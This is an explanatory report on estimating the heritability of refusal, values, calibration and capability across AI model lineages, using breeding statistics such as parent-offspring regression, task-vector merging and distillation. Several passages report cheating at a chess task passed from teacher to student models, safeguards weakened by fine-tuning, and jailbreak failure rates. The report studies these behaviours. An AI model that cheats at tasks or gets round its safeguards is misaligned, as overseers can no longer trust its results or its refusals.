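# Measuring the Heritability of Behavior and Capability in AI Model Lineages

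## Heritability and how AI models descend from one another

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences among its members. Crop and livestock breeders estimate it to learn which traits they can change by choosing the parents of the next generation, and evolutionary biologists use it to study how populations respond to selection. AI models also have parents of a kind. Most developers make a new model by adjusting an existing one, and other developers then adjust the result. It is still largely unknown whether the breeders' statistics work on these lineages, and what they would show about traits such as how readily a model refuses harmful requests.

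### Variance and its parts

The variance of a trait is the average squared distance of individuals from the population mean. Four plants that stand 40, 50, 50 and 60 centimeters tall have a mean height of 50. Their squared distances from it are 100, 0, 0 and 100, so the variance is 50. Geneticists call this the phenotypic variance, V_P, because it concerns the phenotype (what one can observe of an organism) and not the genotype (the genes it carries). The simplest accounting divides it in two:

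V_P = V_G + V_E

V_G is the variance that comes from differences in genes, and V_E is the variance that comes from differences in environment, such as soil, feed or disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* illustrates this with two students, one 6′2″ and the other 4′2″. Suppose someone cloned both students and raised each clone in the other student's environment. If the clones grew to the same heights as their originals, the difference in height would be due to genes. If the heights swapped, it would be due to environment. If both clones reached 5′8″, genes and environment would both have contributed. Plant growers can run this kind of experiment, though it can't be done with people.

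Genetic variance has parts of its own:

V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I

Genes come in variants called alleles, and most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene. A plant might be 1.0 unit tall with two copies of allele a and 2.0 units tall with two copies of allele A. If a plant with one of each is 1.5 units tall, each A adds half a unit, and the resulting variation in height is called additive variance, V_A. If the mixed plant is instead 2.0 units tall, the same as a plant with two A's, height also depends on how the alleles are paired, and the variation due to pairing is called dominance variance, V_D. Interaction variance, V_I, arises when an allele's effect depends on which alleles the organism has at other genes.

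Breeders keep these parts separate because a parent hands on single alleles and breaks up its own pairs and combinations in doing so. A mixed plant that owes its full height to dominance gives allele a to about half its offspring, and their height then depends on what the other parent contributes. The additive part is the one that passes dependably from parents to offspring. Hence there are two heritabilities, a broad-sense one that counts all genetic variance and a narrow-sense one that counts only the additive part:

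H² = V_G / V_P

h² = V_A / V_P

Both run from 0 to 1 and describe a population in its particular circumstances, so an h² of 0.5 for height does not mean that half of anyone's height came from genes. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that an analysis of variance cannot determine even how much genes contribute to the variation in a trait. The accounting above is also simplified, because some genotypes respond to a given environment more than others, and because genotypes and environments can be correlated, as when plants with genes for large size also root in richer soil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many evolutionary biologists assume that these two effects, along with V_I, are generally small.

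Breeders use h² to predict the results of selection. Multiplying it by the chosen parents' advantage over the average candidate gives the expected gain in their offspring. In *Genetic selection against intrauterine growth retardation in piglets*, the phenotypic variance of individual birth weight is 119,480, and the piglets' own additive genetic variance is 8,822, so h² is 0.07 ± 0.024. The sows' genes account for somewhat more of the variance (12,313), and conditions common to a litter account for 11,793. Most of the rest is unexplained. Breeding from the heaviest piglets would therefore raise birth weight only slightly, and the article focuses on the sow instead. Other traits respond better to selection. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues, 2021) cites an average h² of 0.46 for the bodily form of living things, and values of up to about 0.30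 for behavior and life history.

### How one model comes from another

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them by training the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. This is the expensive stage, and few organizations carry it out at scale.

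Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good answers or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Developers often call everything they do after pretraining "post-training". In terms of descent, the base model is the one they start from, even if it has already had some fine-tuning, and the derivative model is the result. The recipe is the data, training method and settings used to produce the derivative from the base. A lineage consists of a base model, its derivatives, their derivatives and so on.

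Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the base model unchanged. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a study of what derivatives take from their ancestors, describes the usual change as a small fraction of the information in the weights. According to the study, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it a format for answering. The derivative also normally keeps the base model's tokenizer, which cuts text into units the network can read. Developers can also freeze the base model's weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to them.

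A model can also descend from another through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's starting weights can be unrelated to the teacher's, so it may have one ancestor for its weights and another for its training text. Distillation can even pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every completion that contained anything besides digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated the step for ten generations in three separate chains. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while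 the original model never did in 300 attempts. These rates may not be typical, since the researchers chose two of the three teachers for their high yield of usable number sequences.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. It generally requires that the models have the same architecture, and it works best when they share an ancestor. A merged model has several parents, which makes merging the nearest thing in AI to sexual reproduction, but averaging dilutes changes in a way that genetic inheritance does not. Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that a change carried by only one of N parents shrinks to 1/N of its size in the average. Quantization, the simplest of these operations, stores the same weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory. Basic quantization involves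 no further training, so the derivative differs from its base model only through rounding.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One of its family trees begins with a Granite 3.1 model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model had eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of descent. The repository has since grown past three million models, by Gilestro's count.

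When lineage records are missing, researchers can sometimes infer descent from behavior. Experiments in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) showed that a fine-tuned model still closely fits the examples its parent was trained on. The researchers used this to work out which models descended from which in 25 model trees, without looking at the weights.

### Four traits and the question about them

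A model's trait is its result on a fixed test. For example, its refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts that it declines to answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so testers often give a model the same prompt several times. A human or a second model then labels each answer as a refusal or not. What the rate means depends on the prompts. Developers want a model to decline to help with a bomb, but declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program is over-refusal. A single rate over mixed prompts would not separate appropriate refusals from over-refusals, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of safety behavior, scores over-refusal separately from compliance.

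As a measured trait, a model's values are its answers to a fixed set of moral or political questions, summarized, for instance, by how often it picks one side of a dilemma. This measure does not show whether anything deeper lies behind the answers.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. A model that answers few questions correctly can still score well if its confidence is equally low.

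The benchmark score is the most familiar of the four and the usual measure of capability. It is typically the share of correct answers on a standard set of problems, for example in mathematics or programming.

Suppose one base model scores ten points higher than another on a mathematics benchmark and also refuses ten points more of a set of harmful prompts. Both are then fine-tuned, and their derivatives may keep some, all or none of each gap. Heritability measures how much the differences among base models reappear among their descendants, across a whole population of models. Comparing heritability between traits shows whether differences in capability persist more strongly than differences in safety.

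Knowledge and reasoning may pass from parent to child models more reliably than behaviors such as refusal. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 2,934 models on six benchmarks and found that knowledge and complex reasoning stayed closer to the parent model than the ability to follow instructions did. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), refusal forms largely in post-training, so a new post-training recipe should be able to change it. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) notes that further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intended the training data to be harmful.

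Other evidence fits the contrast less well. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, refusal and compliance varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, even across several generations. With so few generations, the difference was not statistically significant, and it may be due less to descent than to the two developers, which each apply similar safety training to every release. Values could also behave more like knowledge than like refusal, since *Inherited Weights* attributes a model's cultural defaults and spread of opinions to the pretraining data.

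### Much evolutionary language, few estimates

Writers on AI borrow terms from biology. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a trained model as an organism, and fine-tuning and distillation as its reproduction. *LLM DNA* uses its title as the name for a compact mathematical summary of a model's behavior. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe "hereditary traits" in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date, that came largely from the model whose outputs Gemini had trained on. "Heritability" itself often means only that offspring resemble their parents. The essay *Darwin's LLMs* uses the word in this sense when it lists heritability, variation, and selection among the conditions for evolution.

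Some papers also borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the Price equation for a single model during training. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. Gilestro applies the theory of genetic drift to models that learn from one another's output. Laufer and colleagues measure family resemblance across a large number of real lineages, but the traits they compare, such as license, language and task, come from the models' listings. None of this work estimates h² for model behavior.

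Formal heritability estimates exist for simpler artificial agents. De Carlo and colleagues bred simulated robots made of blocks and joints, selected them for speed, and compared each offspring with the average of its two parents. The heritability (h²) of speed was 0.74 when the robot's genome listed its parts directly and 0.35 when the genome held rules for growing them. The task and the flat terrain were the same, so the way a genome encodes a body can by itself halve the heritability of a trait. Unlike these robots, most language models have neither a genome nor two parents.

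As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published h² for refusal, values or any other safety trait in a lineage of language models. The nearest result comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They put 75 small base models through the same safety training, twice each, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. About half of the variance among models was associated with the pretraining data, about a third with the particular base model trained on those data, and the remaining fifth with the random order of examples in the safety training. These estimates have wide margins of error.

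Chang and colleagues do not call any of these shares a heritability. A geneticist might add the first two, since both were fixed before the safety training began, and read the total of roughly four fifths as something like an H². That reading is an inference from their figures, and it applies to a population in which every model received the same recipe. Public models receive very different recipes, which adds variance unrelated to the base model and would probably lower the share. Estimating an h² would also require separating the additive part of the variance from the rest, which the experiment does not do.

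## What stands in for genes, environment and additive variance

To split the variance in their safety-training experiment, Chang and colleagues only needed to know which base model each derivative came from. Estimating h² also requires deciding what a model's genes are, because additive variance depends on the separate parts of a genotype and whether their effects sum. The table gives the nearest AI counterpart for each genetic term. These matches are inferences across the two fields, and some are loose.

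| Genetic term | Nearest counterpart in a model lineage | Weak point of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | The base model's weights, taken as a whole | Very different weights can produce the same behavior |
| Phenotype | The trait score on a fixed test | Another set of prompts may give another score |
| Environment | Prompt, system prompt, sampling settings, evaluator, chance events in training | Testers can hold most of it constant |
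| Mutation | A lasting change that a recipe makes to the weights | One recipe can change many models in similar ways |
| Allele | A task vector: the difference in weights between a derivative and its base | Task vectors combine well only among models with the same base |
| Sexual reproduction | Merging | Merges of the same parents in the same proportions are identical |
| Additive variance | With one parent, none; in merges, task-vector effects that sum | Merged scores often miss the midpoint |
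| Dominance variance | With one parent, none; in merges, an effect out of proportion to the dose of a task vector | Doses are continuous, while an organism has 0, 1 or 2 copies |
| Interaction variance | Joint effects of different weights or task vectors | With one parent, nothing separates it from additive variance |
| Cultural inheritance | Distillation from a teacher's output | It often works poorly between unrelated models |

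### Candidates for the genotype

The weights are the obvious candidate for genes, because a developer who fine-tunes a model starts from an exact copy of them. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* treats them this way. Its method merges the weights of different parents ("crossover"), makes small random changes to the result ("mutation"), and keeps the models that perform best.

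Most of the copied structure survives ordinary post-training. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Almost every array of weights had changed, including all 291 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the changes were small. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.99 or very close to it in every pair. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that post-training mostly rescales the main components of each weight matrix by a nearly uniform factor and rotates them together. He and Cao suggest that this is why post-training depends so heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

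Heavier training can make a model's weights much less similar to its parent's. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by continuing to pretrain its ordinary Qwen2.5 base models on specialized text, and Wang measured similarities of only 0.52 to 0.75 between these models and their parents. In a pedigree, they still count as offspring like any others.

Different weights can also produce the same output. Wang shuffled the neurons inside one layer of a small Qwen model in a way that left the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding, but the similarity of its weights to those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Geneticists can compare a gene across individuals because it has a known place on a chromosome, whereas a single weight has a fixed meaning only among models that descend from the same base and haven't drifted far from it.

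Training data are a weaker candidate for the role of genes. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, base models trained on the same text still differed in ways that showed up in their derivatives. A derivative also receives only the data's effects on the weights, not the data themselves.

Some researchers define a model's genotype by its behavior instead. *PhyloLM* (2024), which infers family trees from models' output, treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and the possible next tokens (pieces of text) as alleles. *LLM DNA* likewise summarizes a model's behavior as a vector, which it used to detect relationships among 305 models. Both methods are good for finding related models, but using them to measure heritability would be close to circular, because the genotype meant to explain behavior would itself consist of behavior.

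That leaves the identity of the base model, which is just a label. Plant breeders can also work with labels, comparing named varieties in field trials without sequencing them. A label is enough to estimate H², which depends only on how much of the variance lies between groups, but not to estimate h², because a label has no parts whose effects could be added together.

### The environment is mostly the test

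For a finished model, the environment is whatever affects its score from outside the weights. This includes the prompt, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation), the settings that control how random its word choices are, and the evaluator that labels the answers. Chance events during training, such as the order of the examples, also count as environment, much as geneticists count accidents of development under environmental variance (V_E).

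The system prompt alone can hide or reveal a trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to love wolves, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on them under a system prompt that identified the copy as ChatGPT. When they asked the copy about favorite animals under the same system prompt, 97.9% of its answers contained "wolf". The figure was 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt and 13.0% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. The copy's weights were the same in all three tests. With so large an interaction between genotype and environment, a tester who tried only one system prompt could have concluded either that the model had inherited the preference almost completely or that it hadn't inherited it at all.

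Unlike farmers, who can't give every field the same weather, testers can put every model through an identical test. They can also check the evaluator. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which presents a method for merging models safely, scored harmfulness with two different classifier models and found closely matching trends. Holding the test constant shrinks V_E, which raises the heritability even though the models haven't changed.

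### Whether a recipe is a mutation or an environment

A fine-tuning recipe can resemble both genes and environment. A derivative is fine-tuned after it receives its parent's weights, much as an animal is fed or a child is schooled, but the resulting changes become part of the weights that the next generation copies. One way to classify a recipe is to fine-tune the derivative again for a different purpose. The recipe has acted like a mutation if its effect persists, and more like an environment if the effect disappears when the context changes. The wolf preference shows that a recipe can do both, since the preference was stored in the weights but needed the right system prompt to appear.

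*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* comes close to running this test. The researchers fine-tuned small models on one task, such as mathematics problems or summaries, then on another, and looked for traces of the first task in the final models. The final models still fit the examples from the first task's training better than the original base model did in 22 of 24 cases. They fit fresh examples of the same task better in only 11 of 24, about what chance would give. The fit to particular examples was therefore passed down, like a mutation, but a more general fit to the task mostly was not, at least by this measure.

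Recipes are also more repeatable than mutations. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned six image-and-text models on eight tasks and measured how each round of training shifted the model's matching of images to prompts. The shifts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.47 when different models trained on the same task, compared with 0.23 when one model trained on different tasks. Much of the change therefore came from the recipe and depended little on the base model. A popular recipe could push many unrelated lineages in the same direction, and anyone who compared only the results might mistake the shared recipe for shared ancestry. Developers also choose recipes for their expected effects, which raises a separate question about whether heritability still applies.

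### Descent from one parent copies everything

*The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022) describes how, in sexual reproduction, each parent passes on one of its two gene copies at each locus (position in the genome), chosen at random. This random choice gives additive variance its special role. In the earlier plant example, one copy of allele A is enough for the full height of 2.0 units, while plants with two a's reach 1.0. If two mixed plants cross, on average a quarter of their offspring get two a's, and the offspring's mean height is 1.75. A cutting from a mixed plant has the same genes in the same pairs as its parent, so it grows to 2.0.

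The same contrast appears in the covariance between parent and offspring, a measure of how far their trait values vary together. If their environments are unrelated, and leaving aside a small contribution from interactions in the sexual case:

One of two sexual parents: Cov(parent, offspring) = ½ V_A

A single parent that copies itself: Cov(parent, offspring) = V_A + V_D + V_I = V_G

Divided by V_P, the sexual covariance gives half of h², and the clonal covariance gives H².

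Fine-tuning is much more like taking a cutting from a plant. The derivative starts with all of its base model's weights and all the interactions among them. The slope from regressing derivatives on their base models therefore estimates H², but only approximately, because the recipe then alters the copy and may alter some base models more than others. Dominance has no counterpart, since a model has only one copy of each weight. Additive and interaction effects both exist in principle, but a derivative always inherits them together, so no amount of data from one-parent descent would separate them. Training more models in an experiment like that of Chang and colleagues would therefore not yield an h².

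This is a small loss for a developer who plans to make more derivatives of the same kind. Like a grower who propagates plants from cuttings, that developer cares about all of V_G.

### Task vectors and merging bring additivity back

To separate the parts of a genotype, a breeder has to recombine them. In AI the part that developers recombine is the task vector, which they obtain by subtracting the base model's weights from those of a derivative:

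τ = θ_derivative − θ_base

Here θ stands for a model's full list of weights. To merge two derivatives, a developer adds their task vectors back to the base in chosen doses:

θ_merged = θ_base + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂

Task vectors are somewhat like alleles because a developer can include one, leave it out or double it. If a developer adds two task vectors to the base model, each at a dose of one half, the result is the plain average of the two derivative models.

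*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, requires the parents of a merged model to descend from the same pretrained checkpoint, since otherwise their weights don't line up. Common descent alone may not be enough. Wang mixed base models with their derivatives in varying proportions and measured how well each mixture predicted ordinary text. In four families of instruction-tuned models, no mixture did worse than the derivative. For Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 billion parameters, the error rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words) by 800 or more. Continued pretraining can apparently change a model so much that it no longer mixes well with its base, which might be the counterpart of forming a new species.

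Weights always add exactly. Traits need not. Let f(t) be the trait of a mixture that contains a share t of one parent and 1 − t of the other. If the trait changes smoothly along the way, then for the even mixture:

f(½) ≈ ½ [f(0) + f(1)] − ⅛ f″(½)

The bracketed term gives the average of the two parents. The last term depends on the curvature f″, which is zero when the trait changes in a straight line. The merged model then falls exactly midway between its parents, as additive inheritance predicts. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which mixes a fast-answering model with one that reasons at length, bases its theory on a similar assumption, that accuracy follows a straight line apart from a bounded deviation.

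*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) splits such deviations into nonlinearity along a single task vector and the failure of two task vectors to add up, and measures each separately. The first resembles genetic dominance, where a second copy of an allele adds more or less than the first did. The second resembles interaction between genes. The interference is partly predictable, since all eight of the study's advance predictions about the direction of the effect in new pairs of tasks held. How visible it is also depends on the prompt, so a merge can pass a tidily formatted test even though its parts still conflict.

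According to *Model Merging* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning introduces the curvature that makes task vectors interfere. Restricting fine-tuning to a linear approximation of the network improved image models by up to 5 percentage points at combining tasks and by up to 13 at removing them. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that some interference remains even then.

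### Whether merged models score midway

The most direct test of the midpoint comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which averaged a model's weights equally with those of its parent. Training the model to please a judge had lowered its scores by 24 to 38 points on four benchmarks that require finding an answer in a passage. If the trait were additive, averaging would have recovered half of each loss. It recovered 66%, 46%, 32% and 21%, an average of 41%. The midpoint therefore predicted the average recovery fairly well but predicted recovery on individual benchmarks poorly. This evidence comes from only one pair of models.

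Safety followed a different pattern in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which mixed instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their base models in proportions from 10% to 90%. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, safety fell as the base model's share grew, then leveled off near the base model's own score, so it wasn't additive over the whole range. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. That is compatible with additivity but hardly tests it, because the parents' scores were so similar.

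Merged models sometimes beat both parents. *BUMP* (2026) mixed pairs of small image classifiers and found, near each parent, mixtures that were more accurate than that parent. A straight line can't rise above both of its ends, so this is clear evidence of curvature, though in networks far smaller than language models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), combining the task vectors of four or more public derivatives produced a model that outscored the best derivative in three of four model families. This doesn't count against additivity, because a sum of several gains can exceed the largest single gain even when the effects are perfectly additive.

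Developers can also avoid the midpoint on purpose. *SafeMERGE* merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model, and it had the best balance of usefulness and safety among the methods in its comparison. A model's average score may also leave out a good deal. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found only weak correlations between merged models' rankings on benchmarks and their rankings on linguistic knowledge in their internal representations.

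Even where traits do add, merging lacks the genetic lottery. Brothers and sisters differ because each draws a different half of each parent's genes, while two merges of the same parents in the same proportions are the same model. If x₁ and x₂ are the trait values of two unrelated parents from a population with variance V, an additive trait in their equal merge has variance

Var[(x₁ + x₂)/2] = V/2

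so a population that reproduced only in this way would lose half its variation every generation. Random changes to the weights, like those in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, are one way to put some back.

### Genomebook writes the genes in by hand

Corpas's *Genomebook* specifies additive effects instead of searching for them. He gave language-model agents an artificial genome in which 60 loci, with two copies each, govern 26 behavioral traits through additive, dominant and recessive rules. (He gives the number of loci as 55 in his podcast, *Personal Genomics Zone*.) The twenty founders are modeled on historical scientists such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The agents reproduce sexually, with random segregation and new mutations, and some inherited conditions reduce their chances of reproducing.

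Over eight generations and 626 agents, the average leadership score rose from 0.525 to 0.710, and the average score for obsessive focus, which was a disadvantage, fell from 0.775 to 0.601. In repeated simulations without the genetic rules, trait scores stayed flat around the population mean.

V_A exists in this system, and anyone can in principle calculate it, but only because Corpas wrote the rules. The trends mainly confirm that the simulation follows those rules. Estimating the heritability of the agents' behavior would also require measuring how closely it matches the trait scores in their genomes. The genome is added on top of the language model, so the results don't show whether the model's own weights have additive effects.

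### Distillation as a second channel

A student model can resemble its teacher without having copied any of its weights. The extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. It underlies Vo and colleagues' chain of owl-preferring models. In the standard design, as Nief and colleagues describe it, the student again learns only from number sequences, but the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt rather than fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in open-weight ones.

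Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The teacher's system prompt pushes its activity along this direction, and training on the numbers builds a similar push into the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. In genetic terms, the teacher got its preference from its environment, a prompt that doesn't change its weights, but the student has the preference in its genotype, the weights themselves. Animals don't normally pass on acquired habits through their genes.

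Skills and other behaviors can pass this way, as well as tastes. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that counted letters with 95.2% accuracy answered ordinary questions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8%, closing nearly half of the gap with the teacher. Another teacher cheated at a chess task in nearly every game. Its student, trained only on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for each next token, cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. A third teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

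Each of these students started as a copy of the same base model as its teacher, which seems to matter a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from a different family, on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, its letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, no better than before. Direct training raised it to 80.9%, so Nemotron could learn the skill. Blank and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in how models represent concepts internally.

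The shared base is not strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested thousands of teacher–student pairs of small models and compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students trained on neutral numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical size of the gain when it did.

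| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually small, and in the Pythia models the strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's command of language. The training method also mattered, since sharing a base with the teacher gave students no consistent advantage when they learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. However, those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the signal is less hidden there.

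Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights rather than just a small adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model.

The teacher counts as a parent when estimating heritability, but a record of copied weights leaves it out. Its effects also don't simply add to those of the base model. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining and found that the amount of transfer was roughly the product of how well the teacher transmits and how well the student absorbs, with a correction for how close the two stages were. This formula accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out pairs. A product becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale, so whether the two parents' effects count as additive depends on the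 scale of measurement.

A student may inherit a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured every combination of teacher trait and student trait and found that students also pick up preferences similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own preference. Nief and colleagues saw something similar in their wolf experiments, where students often named the wolverine.

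## Regressing derivative models on their base models

The oldest way to estimate heritability is to plot offspring against their parents and fit a straight line. Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), used the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a midparent value. At every height, the children's average deviation from the population mean of 68¼ inches was about two-thirds of their parents'. For example, couples who averaged three inches above the mean had children who averaged two inches above it. Galton called this effect regression, and statisticians later used the word for line-fitting in general.

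Galton thought regression occurs because children also inherit from earlier ancestors, who are average on the whole and dilute the parents' contribution. The modern explanation is that very tall people usually owe their height partly to genes and partly to good nutrition or luck, and pass on only the genes. Regression doesn't make the population more uniform over time, because siblings differ from one another, which restores the spread.

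### What the slope estimates

Let x be a parent's trait and y its offspring's. The usual method, least squares, picks the line y = a + bx that makes the average squared vertical distance from the points as small as possible. For any slope b, the best line passes through the point where both x and y are at their means. The average squared distance is then

Var(y) − 2b Cov(x, y) + b² Var(x)

which is smallest when

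b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

The meaning of this ratio depends on how the offspring inherit. In sexual reproduction, the covariance between one parent and its offspring is ½V_A, so the slope is ½h². The midparent value has the same covariance with the offspring, because it averages two parents who each have that covariance. But averaging two unrelated parents halves the variance to ½V_P, so the slope is V_A/V_P, or h². If offspring grow up in conditions like their parents', a further term raises both slopes. According to *Estimation of Basic Genetic Parameters* (Rosa, 2019), breeders therefore usually regress offspring on fathers, because mothers are more likely to share an environment with their young.

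Galton also pointed out that when he read his table the other way, from children to parents, the midparent deviated from the mean by only a third as much as the child. The halved variance explains this too. The covariance is the same in both directions, but the second slope is the covariance divided by the variance of individual heights, which is twice the variance of midparent heights.

For an organism that copies itself, the slope is H². Galton studied something close to this case in an earlier experiment with sweet peas, which he chose partly because they do not cross-fertilize. The slope for seed diameter was about one-third. The average diameter also fell, from 0.18 inches across his seven sizes of parent seed to about 0.163 inches in their offspring.

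Researchers use the same regression for HIV, treating the patient who transmits the virus as the parent and the patient who catches it as the offspring. The trait is usually the level at which the virus settles in the blood. *A Practical Guide to Estimating the Heritability of Pathogen Traits* (Mitov and Stadler, 2018) explains that the slope would equal H² if the whole virus population were passed on unchanged. But the virus keeps evolving inside each patient, so the slope is too low. In *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait*, Bachmann, Turk and colleagues (2017) estimated heritability at 32% to 46% from pairs of patients with nearly identical viruses, but at as little as 8% when they included pairs with less similar viruses.

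Fine-tuning also changes the copy, and it can do so in a more systematic way. Write a base model's score as x = G + e, where G is the score its weights would produce on average and e is everything else, such as luck in the choice of prompts. A recipe then produces a derivative with the score

y = c + kG + e′

Here c is a shift common to all the derivatives, and k is the share of each difference among base models that survives the recipe. If the errors are unrelated to G and to each other, the slope is

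b = k × V_G/V_P

Geneticists can leave out k because it equals 1 for a faithful copy. A recipe that overwrites the trait has a k near 0. A recipe that exaggerates existing differences has a k above 1, which can push the slope above 1, higher than any heritability can be. With a precise test, V_G/V_P is close to 1, so the slope mostly measures k.

### An example with five base models

Suppose that five base models refuse 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of a set of harmful prompts. A developer fine-tunes each model several times with the same recipe, then averages the refusal rates of each model's derivatives.

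| Base model's refusal rate (x) | Derivatives' average (y) | x − 70 | y − 40 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | −20 | −10 | 200 |
| 60 | 34 | −10 | −6 | 60 |
| 70 | 42 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 44 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 90 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

The products of the deviations average 100, which is the covariance. The squared deviations of the base models average 200, which is their variance. The slope is therefore 100/200 = 0.5, and the fitted line is y = 5 + 0.5x. It predicts derivative averages of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, each within two points of the actual average. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, 14.1 for the base models and 7.2 for the derivatives, which gives 0.99. The mean refusal rate falls from 70% in the base models to 40% in the derivatives.

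The base models' refusal rates correlate almost perfectly with those of their derivatives, and they predict the derivatives' order without error. This correlation is the useful number for a developer who must choose one of the five base models and intends to use this recipe. The slope is 0.5, so a ten-point gap between two base models becomes a five-point gap between their derivatives. The means are the least reassuring of the three measures, because a company that needs a refusal rate of at least 60% would find it in four of the base models but in none of the derivative averages.

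The three numbers can also change independently. If the recipe had taken 30 points from every model, the mean would still have fallen to 40%, but the slope and the correlation would both be 1. Heritability can therefore be high even when a recipe removes most of a safety trait from every model.

In many genetic studies, the slope and the correlation are nearly the same because parents and offspring vary about equally. This is why Bachmann and colleagues, who often could not tell which patient had infected the other, got similar estimates when they assigned the roles at random. But in the refusal example, swapping the base and derivative models would change the slope from 0.5 to 1.95.

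### Noise in the base models' scores

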